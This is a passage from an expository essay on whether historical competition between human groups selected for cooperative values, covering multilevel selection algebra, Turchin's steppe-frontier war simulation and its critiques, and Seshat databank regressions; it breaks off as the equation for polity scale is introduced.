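# Does historical evidence show that competition selects for cooperative values or against them?

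## The question, and how selection can act on groups as well as individuals

Researchers who study social evolution define cooperation as behaviour that benefits others in the group but leaves the person who does it worse off. Examples include paying a tax that one could safely evade and volunteering to fight for one's country. Most people now live in states of millions and depend every day on strangers who do such things. Biologists, anthropologists, economists and historians disagree about how this came about, and much of their disagreement is about competition. Throughout recorded history, human groups have fought, traded with and copied one another, while the people inside each group competed for wealth and rank. Either kind of competition could have changed how willing people are to make sacrifices for others.

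Competition may favour selfish people over generous ones. A person who benefits from what others provide but contributes nothing ends up better off than a neighbour who contributes. If better-off people have more children or attract more imitators, generosity declines. But competition may also favour cooperative groups over divided ones, because a group whose members will fight for the common good and contribute to it can defeat or outlast one whose members will not. Both ideas now appear in arguments about advanced AI, where some writers fear value erosion, the gradual loss of values people care about because those who drop them win in competition.

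The two expectations are compatible. Peter Turchin, a complexity scientist who studies history with mathematical models and large databases, described both in a public debate on whether war produced large societies. He said that selfish traits win within groups, while competition between groups favours cooperative traits. His example was the army volunteer. One recruit among millions does not change the outcome of a war and may well die in it, so a purely self-interested person stays at home. But a country of such people has no army, and its neighbours overrun it. Whether cooperation grows or shrinks over time depends on which of these pressures is stronger.

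### The two-level Price equation

Early accounts of group selection ignored selection within groups. In 1962, the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards supposed that the group's interests prevail when they conflict with the individual's. By the 1970s most biologists had rejected this idea because it left out free-riders, who benefit from cooperation without contributing to it. George Price devised an equation that accounts for selection both within and between groups. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner 2020) sets it out as follows.

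Let z be a person's trait. For cooperation, z is 1 for someone who cooperates and 0 for someone who does not, so the average of z is the share of cooperators in the population. Let w be the person's relative fitness, meaning their contribution to the next generation compared with the average. Then:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when people with a high z also tend to have a high w. This term is the part of the change that comes from selection. E stands for an average, and Δz is the difference in z between a parent and its offspring. E(w Δz) is the part that comes from imperfect transmission, and it is zero if offspring copy their parents exactly.

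When the population consists of groups, the selection part divides in two:

Cov(w, z) = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z) inside each group]

Here W and Z are the average fitness and the average trait of a group. Cov(W, Z) measures between-group selection and is positive when groups with more cooperators grow faster. The remaining term measures within-group selection. It is the covariance between fitness and the trait among the members of each group, averaged over all groups, and is negative when cooperators do worse than the free-riders in their group.

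The equation is an identity that follows from the definitions of its terms, and it predicts nothing by itself. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer who explains that the team will win by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner answers that a newcomer to football does need to know this, and that the equation likewise defines selection. This matters for historical evidence because the algebra does not determine which term is larger. Wynne-Edwards therefore had no grounds for assuming that the group's interests win, and his critics cannot rule it out in advance.

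Biologists still argue about the status of group selection. Gardner regards it as the same process as kin selection, in which altruism spreads because it helps relatives who share the altruist's genes. In his view, the two theories divide the same total effect of selection in different ways. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, notes that other theorists accept this equivalence only under narrow conditions, although the simplest models fit both descriptions. Turchin, a committed supporter of multilevel selection, estimates in *The Controversy over Multilevel Selection* that most evolutionary scientists now see it as either a productive framework or valid but unimportant.

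### When cooperation spreads

The simplest case gives a definite threshold. Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote* *or impede group-beneficial outcomes*, describe a population in which each cooperator pays a cost c and creates a benefit b, which all members of the group share, the cooperator included. Everyone starts from a baseline w₀, so a person's fitness is:

w₀ − cz + bZ

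The condition for cooperation to spread follows in four steps. (These use plain numbers of successors in place of relative fitness, which rescales both terms equally and leaves the sign of the result unchanged.)

1. Members of the same group all receive the same bZ, and differ only in whether they pay c. The within-group term is therefore −c × V_W, where V_W is the average variance of z inside groups.
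2. A group's average fitness is w₀ + (b − c)Z. The between-group term is therefore (b − c) × V_B, where V_B is the variance between the group averages.
3. The sum of the two terms is (b − c)V_B − cV_W, which rearranges to bV_B − c(V_B + V_W).
4. V_B + V_W is the total variance. Dividing by it shows that the sum is positive when V_B / (V_B + V_W) is greater than c/b.

The ratio on the left is F, the share of all variation that lies between groups. Cooperation spreads when

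F > c/b

The biologist W. D. Hamilton derived this rule in 1975. If every group has the same mix of people, F is 0 and cooperation cannot spread, however large the benefit. If each group consists entirely of cooperators or entirely of free-riders, F is 1 and cooperation spreads whenever the benefit is larger than the cost.

Cooperators can become a smaller share of every group and still become a larger share of the whole population. In a small example, two groups have ten people each, with a baseline of 2 successors per person, c = 1 and b = 5. Group A starts with eight cooperators and group B with two.

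| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Successors per cooperator | 5 | 2 | 4.4 on average |
| Successors per free-rider | 6 | 3 | 3.6 on average |
| Cooperators one round later | 40 of 52 (77%) | 4 of 28 (14%) | 44 of 80 (55%) |

In both groups, each free-rider leaves one more successor than each cooperator, so the cooperators' share falls. Their share of the whole population rises because group A, where most of them live, grows much faster. The total variance is 0.25 and the variance between groups is 0.09, so F is 0.36, well above the threshold of 1/5.

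Now suppose that group A starts with six cooperators and group B with four. Costs, benefits and the overall share of cooperators are unchanged, but F is only 0.04. After one round there are 36 cooperators among 80 people, or 45%. Changing how people sort into groups has reversed the direction of selection.

The gain in the table is also temporary. After a second round, cooperators make up about 60% of the whole population, but their share of group A has fallen to 73%. As group A comes to make up nearly the whole population, the overall share of cooperators must fall with group A's. If the two groups stay separate and nothing else happens, free-riders take over both. For cooperation to last, something must keep renewing the differences between groups or limit free-riding within them.

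The rule is limited because it assumes that the cost and benefit of cooperating are fixed. Beheim and Bell show that when payoffs depend on what others are doing, a high F can slow the spread of behaviour that is good for the group. Some groups can get stuck on a poor convention after most of the population has moved to a better one. A group whose members are all alike also does badly when people gain by taking different roles, as when one whale hunter steers and another throws the harpoon.

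Akdeniz and van Veelen point out in *The cancellation effect at the group level* that standard models also let every group compete equally with every other group. Real groups mostly compete with their neighbours. If neighbouring groups resemble each other, a cooperative group gains largely at the expense of other cooperative groups, which cancels some of the advantage of cooperating. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* concludes that this cancellation makes costly cooperation harder to evolve, though still possible.

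### How culture differs from genes

Migration is the main obstacle to group selection on genes. Newcomers bring their genes with them, which makes neighbouring groups genetically similar and keeps F low. Customs can remain different between groups despite migration, because newcomers can learn the local ones.

Smith notes that victors in war have often absorbed the losers instead of killing them. The survivors' genes then enter the victorious population, but their language, law and religion may not if they or their children take up the victors' ways. A culture can therefore disappear in a war that most of its members survive, and a custom can spread without affecting how many children people have.

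Conformity, the tendency to copy what most people nearby do, also keeps groups distinct. If newcomers copy the majority, food sharing moves towards 100% in a group where 80% share and towards zero in a group where 20% do. Variation within groups shrinks, so F rises. Beheim and Bell report that F in human populations is generally much larger for cultural traits than for genetic ones.

Cultural group selection is the spread of a cultural trait because groups that have it defeat, absorb, outlast or are copied by groups that lack it. Smith finds that writers use the term for different mechanisms. In some models, conformity leads people to keep up a behaviour that leaves them worse off than the free-riders around them. In others, contributing is the self-interested choice because the group reliably punishes both people who shirk and people who fail to punish them. Punishment can stabilize almost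 any rule, useful or harmful, and competition between groups then weeds out the harmful ones. Smith quotes the anthropologist Robert Boyd, a founder of the theory, as saying that it predicts norms that are good for the group, "not that people will be altruists".

The evidence for either mechanism is weaker than the theory requires. In the economic games that Smith reviews, players who could learn from others tended to copy the highest earners, who were often the most selfish, and cooperation fell. *Why humans might help strangers* cites mathematical models in which conformist learning hinders the evolution of helping. Players who punish cheats also seem to do so selectively, when it is likely to bring them better treatment later.

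Cooperation can also grow without competition between groups. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, were exhausting their stocks. After about ten years of trial and error, they settled on a system of fishing rights that benefited all of them and exposed cheats quickly. Smith uses the case to show that people acting only from self-interest can design a better arrangement to replace a bad one. A historical rise in cooperation therefore does not by itself show that cultural group selection caused it.

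### Size, institutions and values

Writers on this subject often treat three outcomes as one:

- **Scale** is the number of people or the amount of territory in a polity, which is a politically independent society of any size, from a chiefdom to an empire.
- **Cooperative institutions** are rules and organizations, such as bureaucracies and law courts, that get large numbers of people to act together, willingly or under compulsion.
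- **Cooperative values** are people's own dispositions to be fair, to trust and to help, as distinct from what institutions make them do.

Turchin's debate speech covers all of them. He argues that larger armies win wars, so war favours larger societies, and that large societies fall apart without taxation, professional officials and formal law, so these spread as well. But he also says that "emotions, feelings, and beliefs" hold such societies together, and that strangers refrain from killing one another mainly because they recoil from it, and less because of police and prisons. Each of these claims may be true, but evidence for one is not evidence for the next. For example, an empire can grow by terrorizing its subjects, and a tax office can raise money from people who resent paying.

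The same algebra can apply to the size of states alone. In *Multilevel Selection II*, Turchin describes provincial rulers who gain by breaking away and keeping their own taxes, while large states tend to beat small ones in war. The balance between these pressures decides whether states grow or fragment, as happened in what is now France when the Carolingian empire broke up in the ninth century. Either can happen without anyone in the provinces becoming fairer or more trusting. ProSocial World's *Multilevel selection is a productive theoretical framework* gives "prosocial norms and institutions" as the traits of central interest. The phrase covers both what people feel they ought to do and what officials can make them do.

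Institutions and values are hard to tell apart because they can produce the same behavior. A merchant who keeps a contract may be honest or afraid of the court. The difference shows when nobody is watching or when the court closes. Institutions might even replace values, since people who are not much inclined to be fair will behave well enough where cheating is reliably punished.

People's statements about their values are also an uncertain guide. Smith gives the example of Mukogodo parents in Kenya, who express a preference for sons but invest more in their daughters. Historians of the distant past cannot observe dispositions at all, so they have to use proxies, which are measured variables that stand in for ones they cannot measure. The proxies that survive best are things like monuments, legal codes and the extent of a state's territory.

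### Forms of competition

Turchin and Gavrilets (2021), in *Tempo and Mode in Cultural Macroevolution*, list war, cultural exchange and selective imitation as ways that groups compete. Groups also compete through trade and by attracting migrants. *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* models competition for migrants, with groups that grow when their members earn more than people elsewhere.

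These routes carry different traits. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* contrasts radio use, which neighbouring crews can infer from a boat's antennas and copy, with a good method of bookkeeping, which outsiders never see. The bookkeeping can still spread if groups that lack it fail and groups that have it expand. Tim Tyler, a commenter on Turchin's speech, objected along similar lines that culture can spread without killing anyone, and gave Starbucks as an example. Turchin replied that war matters because it is the most intense form of competition between groups, and that the killing itself is irrelevant.

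The form of competition probably also affects what kind of cooperation it rewards. Beheim and Bell consider two culturally different peoples on either side of a frontier. If they only raid each other, one would expect parochial cooperation, in which people cooperate within their own group and are indifferent or hostile to outsiders. If they need each other's goods, or each other's help in a bad year, people who are generous to strangers may have the advantage.

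We therefore need to ask, for each body of evidence, what the researchers measured and which form of competition they studied. Maps of empires record scale, while databanks of offices and law codes record institutions. Experiments in which people divide real money with a stranger come closest to measuring values, but researchers can only run them on living people.

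## A simulation of war and empire in Africa and Eurasia, 1500 BCE to 1500 CE

*War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) used a computer simulation to test whether war between societies spread the norms and institutions that hold large states together. It simulated 3,000 years of warfare on a map of Africa and Eurasia, then compared where large states formed in the simulation with where they existed in history. The two maps were very similar. Researchers disagree about what the similarity means, because the simulation is built on the assumption that cooperative societies win wars, and the historical maps record only the scale of states.

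### The steppe frontier

The Eurasian steppe is a belt of grassland that runs from eastern Europe to northern China. Nomads herded animals there and fought on horseback, and farming societies lived along its edges. Turchin and colleagues argue that war was most intense near the edge of the steppe, for two reasons. Nomads destroyed weak and divided farming states. They also developed and spread new ways of fighting, including chariots, mounted archery and heavy cavalry, which the farming states then used against one another. If war spreads cooperation, large states should have appeared first beside the steppe and later further away.

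Some simpler evidence points the same way. Turchin's *Warfare and the Evolution of Social Complexity* (2010) reports that more than 90% of the largest historical empires arose on steppe frontiers. It also reports that conquered cities suffered genocide about ten times as often in steppe-frontier wars as in wars between culturally similar groups. If this is right, the frontier had both conditions that favour selection between groups: neighbouring societies differed greatly, and the losers often disappeared.

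Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020), in *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe predict the evolution*, found that large states were more common near the steppe and where people had farmed for longer. They found no support for the influential idea that large states were more common where the land had more potential for productive farming. However, distance from the steppe is only a proxy for the intensity of war, and other things may vary with it, such as access to overland trade.

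### How the simulation works

The simulation divides Africa and Eurasia into squares of 100 by 100 kilometres. It includes only squares with farming and adds more as farming spreads. The simulation leaves the steppe empty and has no nomads, only the military technology that Turchin and colleagues credit to the steppe frontier.

Each farming square starts as an independent polity and has two lists of ones and zeros, which show the local community's military technologies and its ultrasocial traits. Turchin and colleagues' examples of ultrasocial traits include trust in people from other ethnic groups, professional bureaucracies, formal education and world religions.

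In each round, squares on the border of a polity pick a direction at random and may attack the neighbour they find there. Coastal squares can also attack other coasts within a certain distance. The result depends on the power of the two polities:

attacker's power = 1 + βUS

defender's power = 1 + βUS + γE

U is the average number of ultrasocial traits per square in the polity, and S is the number of squares. E is the elevation of the attacked square in kilometres, which makes mountains easier to defend. The constants β and γ set how much the traits and the mountains count. Multiplying U by S gives the total number of ultrasocial traits in all the polity's squares, so a polity with no such traits has a power of 1, however large it is. The chance that the attack succeeds is:

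(attacker's power − defender's power) / (attacker's power + defender's power)

If the attacker is weaker, the attack always fails. If β and γ are both 1, an attacker with ten squares and two traits in each has a power of 21, and a defender with five squares and one trait in each has a power of 6 on flat land. The attack then has a 56% chance of success (15/27). If the attacked square is two kilometres above sea level, the defender's power rises to 8 and the attacker's chance falls to 45%.

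A successful attacker annexes the square. The losing community may then copy the attacking square's whole list of ultrasocial traits, the zeros as well as the ones. Turchin and colleagues call this ethnocide. It stands for religious conversion, assimilation and the replacement of local elites, and also for expulsion and killing. Its probability is:

ε_min + (ε_max − ε_min)M − γ₁E

M is the share of the military technologies that the attacking square has. On flat land, the probability of copying is the constant ε_min when the attacker has none of the technologies and the constant ε_max when it has all of them. The constant γ₁ sets how much mountains reduce this probability.

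In this simulation, the only effect of military technology, such as chariots, is to make a victory more likely to wipe out the loser's traits. It does not help a polity win. "Intense" warfare here therefore means decisive rather than frequent warfare.

Ultrasocial traits also appear and disappear by chance, and a square is much more likely to lose one than to gain one. This imbalance represents selection within groups. Without warfare, the share of traits present would settle at the probability of a gain divided by the combined probability of a gain or a loss. For example, if a loss were 19 times as likely as a gain, squares would have 5% of the traits on average.

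Finally, a polity can collapse into single squares. Collapse becomes more likely as the polity grows and less likely as its average number of ultrasocial traits rises. Ultrasocial traits therefore help a polity win wars and stay together.

At the start, every square next to the steppe has all the military technologies and no other square has any. The technologies then spread from neighbour to neighbour, and no square ever loses one. Near the steppe, conquered squares usually take on the winner's traits, so the squares of a growing polity become alike and ultrasocial traits spread faster than they disappear. Far from the steppe, most conquests leave the loser's traits unchanged, and chance losses keep ultrasocial traits rare. Large states should therefore appear first near the steppe, then farther away as the technologies spread.

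### Imperial density and the fit

Turchin and colleagues used historical atlases to map, century by century, all polities larger than about 100,000 square kilometres. They counted how often each farming square lay inside one of these polities and called the result imperial density. It is high in Egypt, the Near East, Central Asia and China, because large states held these regions for much of the period.

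The comparison covers 2,647 farming squares in each of three eras, or 7,941 data points. The simulated values are averages over 20 runs. The measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the historical map that the simulated map accounts for. R² is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the maps are unrelated. Turchin and colleagues also switched off parts of the simulation to see which mattered.

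| Version | 1500–500 BCE | 500 BCE–500 CE | 500–1500 CE | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Mountains have no effect | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Military technology does not affect copying | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Military technology starts in random places | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

The full simulation explains 65% of the variance, compared with 16% without the effect of spreading military technology. All four versions use the same coastlines, deserts and farmland, so these features alone cannot produce the match. The full simulation also reproduces the broad historical sequence, with large states appearing first in Mesopotamia, Egypt and northern China, then around the central Mediterranean and in western Europe, northern India and southern China, and last in places such as Japan and northern Europe.

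The test is less demanding than its number of data points suggests. A single empire the size of Rome fills well over a hundred neighbouring squares, so the squares are far from independent. Turchin and colleagues also tuned the simulation to the maps it had to match. Turchin says in *How Do You Fit an Elephant?* that they varied four of its 12 parameters to improve the fit. The match is therefore not a prediction of data the researchers had not yet seen, though it does not depend on exact settings, since R² stays at about 0.5 or better over a broad range.

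Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, criticised the comparison in a letter to the journal. In an early draft, *Did chariots & cavalry drive social complexity for 3,000 yrs.?* (2013), he argued that starting the technology in random places was a poor alternative, and that it would be better to start it in societies that were already complex in 1500 BCE, such as Egypt and Mesopotamia. Thomas suspected that the results would be the same, which would leave the steppe with no special role. Turchin replied in *How Do You Eat an Elephant?* that all regions start equal in the simulation, and that Egypt and Mesopotamia still emerge as early centres. This is a strength of the 2013 design, but it does not show how Thomas's version would perform.

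Thomas also questioned the direction of cause and effect. Archaeologists have evidence that chariots first spread through the Near East as prestige objects that elites copied from one another, and became important in war only later. Large states might therefore have come before the military technology. Turchin and colleagues did not answer this point in their published reply, which the journal limited to 500 words.

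The simulation's dates are also a problem. It places every technology along the whole steppe border in 1500 BCE, but *Horse genetics, archaeology, and the beginning of riding* dates the increase in material evidence for riding on the steppe to about 1200–1000 BCE, although riding itself may be much older. Chariots were in use by 1500 BCE, so the error affects cavalry most.

### The reimplementation

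Madge, Colavizza and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Simulations of Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World*, rewrote the simulation from scratch and published their code. Their R² values for the three eras were 0.66, 0.66 and 0.49, as good as the original's or better. The figures are not strictly comparable, because they included deserts, which the original left out of the comparison, but the main result does not come from a programming error.

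They did find differences between the 2013 paper and the program behind it. In the program, military technology spreads only when one square tries to attack another, whether or not the attack succeeds. They also set ε_max to 2, as an earlier reimplementation had, instead of the published value of 1. When ε_max is 2, a conquered square on flat land is certain to copy its attacker once the attacker has half of the technologies.

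Madge and colleagues then found that the simulation did not reproduce the size, shape or lifetime of individual empires. In the area that Rome ruled, a typical run contained a few large polities and a great many small ones, most of them a single square. This is because every polity has at least a 5% chance of collapsing in each two-year round, so fewer than one in twelve would last a century. The simulation matches history only in the averages, which show how often any large state occupied a given place.

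The simulation matched recorded battles poorly. Squares in the same polity cannot attack each other, so the simulation has the most fighting where large states are rare. It produced a very large number of attacks in sub-Saharan Africa, where few battles are documented. When Madge and colleagues looked only at Europe, the Middle East and North Africa, R² was mostly between 0.1 and 0.4. Their list of battles came from Wikipedia and probably covers Western history best, so some of the mismatch may come from missing records. Imperial density matched the population of cities much better, with R² between 0.5 and 0.75.

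The most important test changed how polities choose their targets. In the original simulation, they attack in random directions. Madge and colleagues wrote a "greedy" version in which polities are more likely to attack weak neighbours than strong ones. R² fell from 0.66 to 0.22 in the first era, from 0.66 to 0.39 in the second and from 0.49 to 0.26 in the third. Large states quickly filled all available land, including regions with few large states in the historical record.

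The steppe also made little difference in the greedy version. When Madge and colleagues gave the military technologies to randomly chosen squares, the results hardly changed. With random attacks, conquest is slow and polities often collapse, so a polity can become and stay large only if its squares have many ultrasocial traits. Those traits become common only where military technology makes losers copy winners. With greedy attacks, polities win often enough to grow large without many ultrasocial traits.

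In this simulation, the steppe explains where empires formed only if conquest is inefficient. Real rulers did not choose their enemies at random, and Madge and colleagues call the assumption of random choice unrealistic. But the greedy version is also unrealistic. For example, its armies do not weaken as they move further from home, as real armies did. That weakening would have limited how fast empires could absorb weak neighbours. A greedy version with such limits might fit well and might give the steppe a role again. The result does not refute the steppe-frontier hypothesis, but it makes the 2013 fit weaker evidence for it.

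### Whether the traits represent cooperation

The simulation could be right about the steppe and still provide little evidence about cooperation. Thomas (2014), in *If we have mis-communicated, should we call the whole thing off?*, objects that nothing in the program makes the "ultrasocial traits" ultrasocial. They are ones and zeros that add to a polity's power, and could represent any resource or skill that does the same. Thomas makes the same objection to "warfare", which could represent any process by which powerful polities gain territory, such as colonization or migration.

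Turchin argues that ultrasocial traits have drawbacks, whereas a good climate, which also makes a society powerful, has none. People who trust each other do not have to spend the night guarding their animals, for example, but they are easy targets for groups that take advantage of them. Large-scale cooperation is therefore fragile, unlike a favourable climate. Turchin admits that the simulation represents this "in a very simple way".

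The program represents the burden of ultrasocial traits only by assuming that squares lose these traits more easily than they gain them. This assumption rules out climate as an interpretation of the traits, but it still allows anything hard to build and easy to lose that makes a state stronger and more stable. A network of informers that keeps the provinces obedient would fit the equations as well as trust does. The program also doesn't distinguish trust from bureaucracy, although trust is a value and bureaucracy is an institution.

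The simulation contains no individual people, so it does not model anyone deciding whether to contribute, or free-riders doing better than neighbours who do. Turchin and colleagues chose a rate at which traits disappear and showed that conquest can outweigh this loss under certain conditions. This shows that their theory is coherent, but not how quickly real societies lost trust or public spirit when there was no threat of war.

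Turchin and colleagues replied to Thomas that the model's ability to match the data "speaks for itself". Turchin pointed to the versions with parts switched off, which fitted worse, and invited his critics to build a rival simulation and see whether it did as well. He contrasted his theory with the view that geography and the history of farming explain where large states arose, which he associates with Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*. The switched-off versions do count against that view, but they all keep the ultrasocial traits and the rule that these traits win wars. Testing whether the traits matter would require removing them while keeping the warfare.

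### Simulations without ultrasocial traits

James Bennett of the University of Washington built such a rival, using the same historical maps. In Bennett (2016), *Repeated Demographic-Structural Crises Propel the Spread of Large-scale Agrarian States*, states consist of farmers and a warrior elite. The warriors conquer land together as long as there is land to take. Once the state can no longer expand, the elite keeps growing until it runs short of land and income, and a civil war splits the state in two. The halves fight each other and expand outwards, which spreads large states into new regions.

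This simulation has no ultrasocial traits and no military technology spreading from the steppe. It explained 60% of the variance in imperial density over the 3,000 years, and 66% when Bennett added an early state in the Indus Valley. That is about as good as the 2013 result, though the mechanism is quite different.

The 2016 simulation also shows that a good overall score can hide large regional errors. States spread too early in East Asia and too late in Europe, and the two errors partly cancelled out in the totals. In the simulation, states reached India from the east, when historically they came through Persia, and no Persian or Roman empire arose.

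*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World* (Bennett, 2022) added nomads to the simulation. In this version, horse cavalry appears north of the Black and Caspian Seas in about 1000 BCE and takes some 500 years to spread across the steppe. Nomads with cavalry extort payments from nearby farming states, which respond by improving their armies. Bennett measures the improvement by the number of fighting men that one supply officer can support per 100 kilometres, which starts at 1.1 and can roughly double under pressure from large nomadic confederations. States further away then improve their armies to keep up with their neighbours.

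The 2022 simulation explained 73% of the variance. It also reproduced the sudden growth of the largest states after about 600 BCE, which the earlier simulations had not. When Bennett removed the nomads, very large states did not form. When he let armies everywhere improve slowly as world population grew, fairly large states of equal strength formed, and none came to dominate the others. These results support the claim that pressure from the steppe helped to create the largest empires.

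It gives much less support to the claim that war did so by spreading cooperative traits. Bennett concludes that trade, particular institutions and cultural packages are "unneeded in the model to explain much of the observed variance". He expects them to matter more once researchers have finer data, and thinks they may explain why his simulation fails in some places.

The figures of 73% and 65% come from unequal tests. Bennett started with small states in the Nile valley, the Fertile Crescent and the Yellow River valley, at roughly their historical dates, while Turchin and colleagues gave no region a head start. Bennett also supplied dates for improvements in farming and transport, and adjusted some settings to match known events. For example, he set the population at which nomads form confederations so that the first one would appear at about its historical date.

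Bennett's simulation still gets some large regions wrong. After 500 CE it fills Europe with a few very large states, but Europe actually had many smaller ones. In *Escape from Rome*, the historian Walter Scheidel asked why no second Roman empire arose in Europe, when China reunited again and again. Bennett presents the simulation in *Exploring Alternative Ancient Histories* as a way to investigate such puzzles, but so far its Europe is too similar to China.

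Bennett's results also do not show that cooperation was unimportant. He programmed his simulated warriors to fight together for their state until land runs short. A state may also double its army's reach through better administration or greater loyalty, and the supply figure would not distinguish these from better weapons. Both researchers can reproduce much of the map of empires, but they had to assume the cooperation that made those empires possible.

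## Statistical tests on the Seshat databank

Simulations can show that war would spread cooperative traits under certain assumptions, but testing whether it did requires historical evidence. In 2011, Turchin and his colleagues began building Seshat, a databank of coded historical and archaeological facts about past polities. In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022), Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues used Seshat to compare 17 possible causes of the growth of states. The spread of iron and cavalry predicted growth best. Farming and military technology also helped to predict it, while public works and trade did not.

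In *Peter Turchin's new book*, Turchin calls this article the project's "crowning achievement". He takes it as evidence that competition between societies, mostly war, was the main reason societies became so large and complex. Critics object that the study does not measure cooperation, and that societies that already cooperated well may have fought more wars.

### What the databank records

The 2022 study covers 373 polities, the earliest from 9600 BCE and the latest from 1900 CE. They come from 35 regions, each about 100 kilometres across, such as Iceland, the Paris Basin and the part of Italy around Rome. Turchin and colleagues divided the world into ten parts and, in each, chose at least one region where complex societies appeared early, one where they appeared late and one in between. For each region, they recorded the polity that held it at 100-year intervals.

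This design keeps researchers from picking only famous empires. It also means that a conquest can make a region's figures jump. When Rome annexed Egypt, the polity that held Upper Egypt became several times larger, although the Egyptians need not have become more cooperative.

The study tries to explain three outcomes:

- Scale combines a polity's population, its territory and the population of its largest settlement. It is logarithmic, so a value of 3 corresponds to about 1,000 people and a value of 6 to about a million.
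- Hierarchy is the average number of levels in the army, the administration and the pattern of settlements.
- Governance is the share of 11 features that a polity had. They include full-time bureaucrats, examinations for officials, a formal legal code, courts, and professional soldiers and officers.

The first outcome measures size and the other two measure institutions. None of them measures cooperative values.

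Some researchers distrust the codes themselves. Basava, François and Whitehouse (2023), in *The Benefits and Challenges of Linked Datasets for Cliodynamics and Comparative Anthropology*, report the criticism that the research assistants who enter the data know too little of the specialist literature, and that a simple code cannot capture historians' debates. Seshat does let researchers record some disagreement by entering a range of values or several conflicting expert opinions. Basava and colleagues also note that the societies in Seshat tend to be larger and more complex than those in databases that anthropologists built from fieldwork. François and Whitehouse both worked on the 2022 study, so they are not hostile to this kind of research.

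### Regression on past values

Large states tend to have advanced weapons, but this correlation does not show which came first. The 2022 study therefore uses what Turchin and colleagues call dynamic regression. It tests whether a predictor's value in one century helps to predict the outcome in the next, after allowing for the outcome's own earlier value. In simplified form:

outcome now = constant + b × (outcome a century ago) + g × (predictor a century ago) + random error

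The constants b and g come from fitting the equation to the data. Suppose two regions had states of the same size in 500 BCE, but only one had cavalry. If the region with cavalry usually had the larger state a century later in such pairs, g is positive. The full version has many predictors and can include terms for the influence of nearby regions and of regions with related languages.

Economists call a relationship of this kind Granger causality. It is weaker than ordinary causality. A falling barometer helps to predict a storm but does not cause it. Turchin and colleagues acknowledge that the method is "insufficient for making absolute claims of causality". An unmeasured factor could have led to both cavalry and larger states.

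The next problem is which predictors to include. Each of the 17 can be in the equation or out of it, which makes 2¹⁷, or 131,072, combinations. Adding a predictor always improves the fit to the existing data, even if the predictor is irrelevant. Turchin and colleagues therefore ranked the combinations by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalizes complicated equations:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

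Here k is the number of constants to fit, and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are if the equation is right. A lower AIC is better. An extra predictor adds 2 to the first term, so it lowers the AIC only if it raises ln L by more than 1. By convention, an equation whose AIC is more than 10 above the lowest has essentially no support.

Historians do not know many of the facts that such an equation needs. Turchin and colleagues filled the gaps by multiple imputation, making 20 complete copies of the data with different plausible values. Where two experts disagree, each opinion appears in about half of the copies. Where historians put a population at between 1,000 and 2,000, each copy contains a random number from a bell curve centred on 1,500. Where a value was missing, the researchers estimated it from the polity's other characteristics and added a random error. They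 did this only for predictors, because filling in the outcomes could bias the results.

A result that depends on particular guesses will vary from copy to copy, which shows that it is uncertain. The researchers also resampled each copy 500 times, drawing whole regions at random because centuries in the same region resemble one another. This gave them 10,000 versions of the data for checking their results. But estimated values contain no new historical information, and Turchin and colleagues say more research by specialists would be a much better solution.

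The researchers apply a stricter rule to military technology, counting a weapon as absent unless they find evidence that the society used it. Large, literate societies leave more evidence, so this rule may exaggerate how much better armed they were. Recoding missing data as absence caused more serious problems in another Seshat study, on moralizing gods.

### Which predictors survived

Four predictors had a significant effect on at least two of the three outcomes. The P values below give the probability of finding an effect at least this strong if the predictor had none.

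| Predictor | Scale | Hierarchy | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and cavalry | P < 0.000001 | P < 0.000001 | P < 0.000001 |
| Military technology | Not significant | P < 0.01 | P < 0.01 |
| Crop yield per hectare | P < 0.05 | P < 0.01 | P < 0.01 |
| Time since farming began | P < 0.001 | P < 0.001 | Not significant |

The other 13 predictors had no significant effect on any outcome. Six represent the idea that states grew because they were useful: public works, irrigation, large cities, markets, money, and writing and records. Two represent the idea that population or territory creates a need for government. Three represent conflict inside societies: the number of social classes, the length of the chain of command, and reliance on grain, which rulers can store and tax more easily than root crops. The last two are human sacrifice and belief in supernatural punishment for wrongdoing.

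With so many combinations to choose from, some weak predictors will enter the best equations by luck, but luck does not plausibly explain the result on iron and cavalry, which is very strong for all three outcomes. The theories about useful states did much worse than the theories about war. The best equations that combined farming with usefulness had AICs 23 to 63 higher than the best equations overall.

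That is strong evidence against public works or trade as the main cause of growth, at least as the study measures them. The measures are crude. For example, the trade variable records only whether a polity had marketplaces, not how much its people traded or with whom. Turchin and colleagues think that public works and money probably helped to maintain large states once they existed.

The method can do better than simple correlation, as the results for farming show. Crop yields correlate only weakly with the three outcomes in the same century (R² between 0.24 and 0.32), yet they help to predict the outcomes a century later. Farming also acted slowly. In a separate comparison of 88 regions where farming was common by 500 BCE, the most common delay between the start of farming and the first state of at least 100,000 square kilometres was about 2,000 years. In 23% of these regions, no such state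 appeared before 1500 CE.

The best equations have an R² of 0.89 to 0.92, partly because they include the outcomes' own past values. A state's size or organization in one century is a good guide to what it will be in the next, whatever the cause. Without those past values, R² falls to between 0.58 and 0.71. Even these lower figures partly reflect the fact that large states and cavalry both persist for centuries, so they can correlate without one causing the other. Neither set of figures measures how much of the change from one century to the next is explained by iron, cavalry and farming.

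Turchin and colleagues also predicted the outcomes in each of the ten parts of the world with an equation fitted to the other nine. These predictions had an R² of about 0.9, so it is unlikely that one continent produced the whole result. Like the main figures, though, these predictions start from each polity's condition a century earlier.

### What the equation for size implies

The published equation for scale shows how large the effects are:

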